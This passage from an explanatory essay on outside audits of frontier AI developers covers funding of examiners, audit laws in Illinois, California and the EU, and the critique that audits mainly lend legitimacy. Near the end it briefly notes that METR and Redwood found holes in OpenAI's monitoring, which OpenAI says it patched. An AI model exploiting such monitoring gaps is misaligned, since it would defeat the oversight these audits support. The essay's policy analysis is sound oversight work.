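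Donors who fear AI may create the opposite bias by preferring evaluators who find alarming things. METR's conclusion that the risk from Anthropic's automated research was very low is slightly more credible because it probably wasn't the most useful finding for raising money.

An insurer has reason to assess a danger accurately, because it loses money if it underestimates one. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has combined inspection with insurance since 1866, when boiler explosions were common. But insurers limit what they will pay. If an AI disaster cost $50 billion and the policy paid out at most $500 million, the insurer would bear 1% of the loss and have little reason to study how losses could exceed its limit. Insurers also rely on records of past losses, which don't exist for the most serious AI risks, and they usually keep their inspections private.

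An examiner funded by government doesn't depend on developers or donors for money. Government funding can also come with legal powers, though the UK AI Security Institute tests models without any general power to demand access. But ministers may want AI companies to invest in their country, and a new administration can change an agency's priorities. Governments may also struggle to match the salaries that developers offer. Secure public funding did not stop the bank supervisors in New York from being too deferential.

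A mixture of funding sources would probably work best. A levy could fund routine audits, with an independent body choosing the auditors, while donors and governments could pay for investigations that the levy's board was reluctant to commission. Each group of examiners could then repeat some of the others' tests, as the engineers in Gujarat did.

### What the law requires

Most current rules cover who may act as an auditor and what the auditor must report. None of the rules in the table stops the developer from choosing its own auditor.

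| Measure | Timing | Is outside examination compulsory? | Who chooses the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; the state must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 | No | Whoever commissions the assessment, usually the developer |
| California AB 1405 | In law since 9 September 2026; auditors must register from 1 January 2029 | No | Whoever commissions the audit |
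| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | Yes for companies that sign it, with exceptions | The developer |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Only as a voluntary pledge | Apparently the developer |

#### Illinois SB 315

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a company that qualifies as a large frontier developer after the start of 2028 will have 90 days before the audit requirement applies. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Such standards for frontier AI will have to be written in about the next 13 months.

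Law firms disagree about how much the audit covers. Skadden says the auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the Act and also assesses the company's internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits of models' risks and the measures against them. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring an "independent audit of compliance" with one section, on frontier AI frameworks, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same scope.

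The narrower reading is better supported, because DLA Piper quotes the statute's words. Under it, the auditor would check whether a company followed the safety framework it wrote for itself. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass more easily than one with a demanding framework.

The rules on access and independence are stronger. Wilson Sonsini reports that the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. Before the bill became law, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reported that it barred the auditor and developer from having any financial interest in each other except the audit fee, which couldn't depend on the result. Accenture would probably not qualify to audit Anthropic under that rule. The developer must publish a high-level summary of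 the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, though outsiders may learn little from a summary that the audited company publishes itself.

#### California SB 813 and AB 1405

California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed SB 813. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations". They may charge the companies they assess a market rate, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. But the law doesn't require anyone to hire one in order to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California.

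Developers may still want an audit, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. Removing that defence was probably wise, because it would have given companies a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

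AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law bars unregistered people from selling or conducting the audits it covers. Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company they are auditing, or audit a company if they have a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the state can investigate and remove the auditor from the registry. CIO Dive notes that businesses could already commission independent tests, so the two laws mainly affect who can claim to be qualified to do them.

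Gujarat had safeguards similar to the registry when a large share of its auditors' reports were false. It certified auditors and could strike them off, but nobody routinely repeated their measurements, so the regulator seldom had proof that a report was wrong. California's complaints system could help, since a company's own staff may know that an audit was careless. Rechecking a random sample of finished audits would be a better safeguard, and the state may be able to add this through its regulations.

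SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses internal controls needed to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, the registry may not cover voluntary reviews such as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report.

#### The EU Code, federal proposals and the Accord

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. It can also skip the test if it searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for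 the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is understandable while evaluators are so few, but it gives a developer little reason to help the field grow. Whether a search was serious also depends on the terms the developer offered. A developer that offered an evaluator five days and kept a veto over publication might truthfully report that it found no one.

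No US federal law requires frontier developers to be audited, and the FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. The White House Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. Because it is voluntary, a company that chose a friendly auditor, or none, would risk embarrassment but not a fine. The Accord could still help journalists and investors, who can ask each of the six signatories which auditor it has hired and on what terms.

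### The objection that audits mainly lend legitimacy

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits can reassure the public without controlling what they are supposed to control. He was writing about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors there often could not judge the work itself, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for checking it. Power described two ways this can go wrong. The organisation may build a department that satisfies the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, or the audit may make the work worse because staff do what is easy to document.

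Both could happen at an AI developer. It could keep impressive records of its release gate while executives made launch decisions outside it, or testers could choose evaluations that produce tidy records over ones that might reveal something new. The Illinois audit is especially open to Power's criticism because it may examine compliance with a company's framework without assessing whether the framework is any good.

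In January 2021, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, announced that an independent audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. The audit had covered only one use of the software, and critics complained that the announcement made it sound much broader. Critics of frontier AI evaluations make a similar charge. One reader, commenting on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, accused OpenAI of demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then "taking full credit" for an independent investigation.

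For years, Gujarat's audits were close to what Power describes. Factories bought reports, the regulator filed them, and the pollution continued. But when the researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, the reports became more accurate and the worst polluters cut their emissions. Power's objection therefore applies to badly designed audits, but it is a poor argument against having audits at all.

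Defenders of AI evaluations can also point to changes developers have made. Anthropic revised parts of its 2025 risk report after METR's questions, and OpenAI says it patched the holes that METR and Redwood found in its monitoring. But correcting a report or patching a flaw is much easier for a developer than delaying a model. When OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, it attributed the decision to its own tests.

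Even an audit that doesn't change a company's conduct can be useful if it states clearly what the auditor could not check, because outsiders then know which claims still lack evidence. Outsiders are most likely to be misled when the company publishes a short summary that omits those limits. The wording of the Illinois summaries will therefore matter, as will whether anyone can compare them with the full reports.

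To find out whether the reform had worked, the researchers in Gujarat went back about six months later and measured the pollution themselves rather than rely on the auditors' reports. No one appears to have published an equivalent study of whether a frontier developer's releases, staffing or test times changed after an audit.
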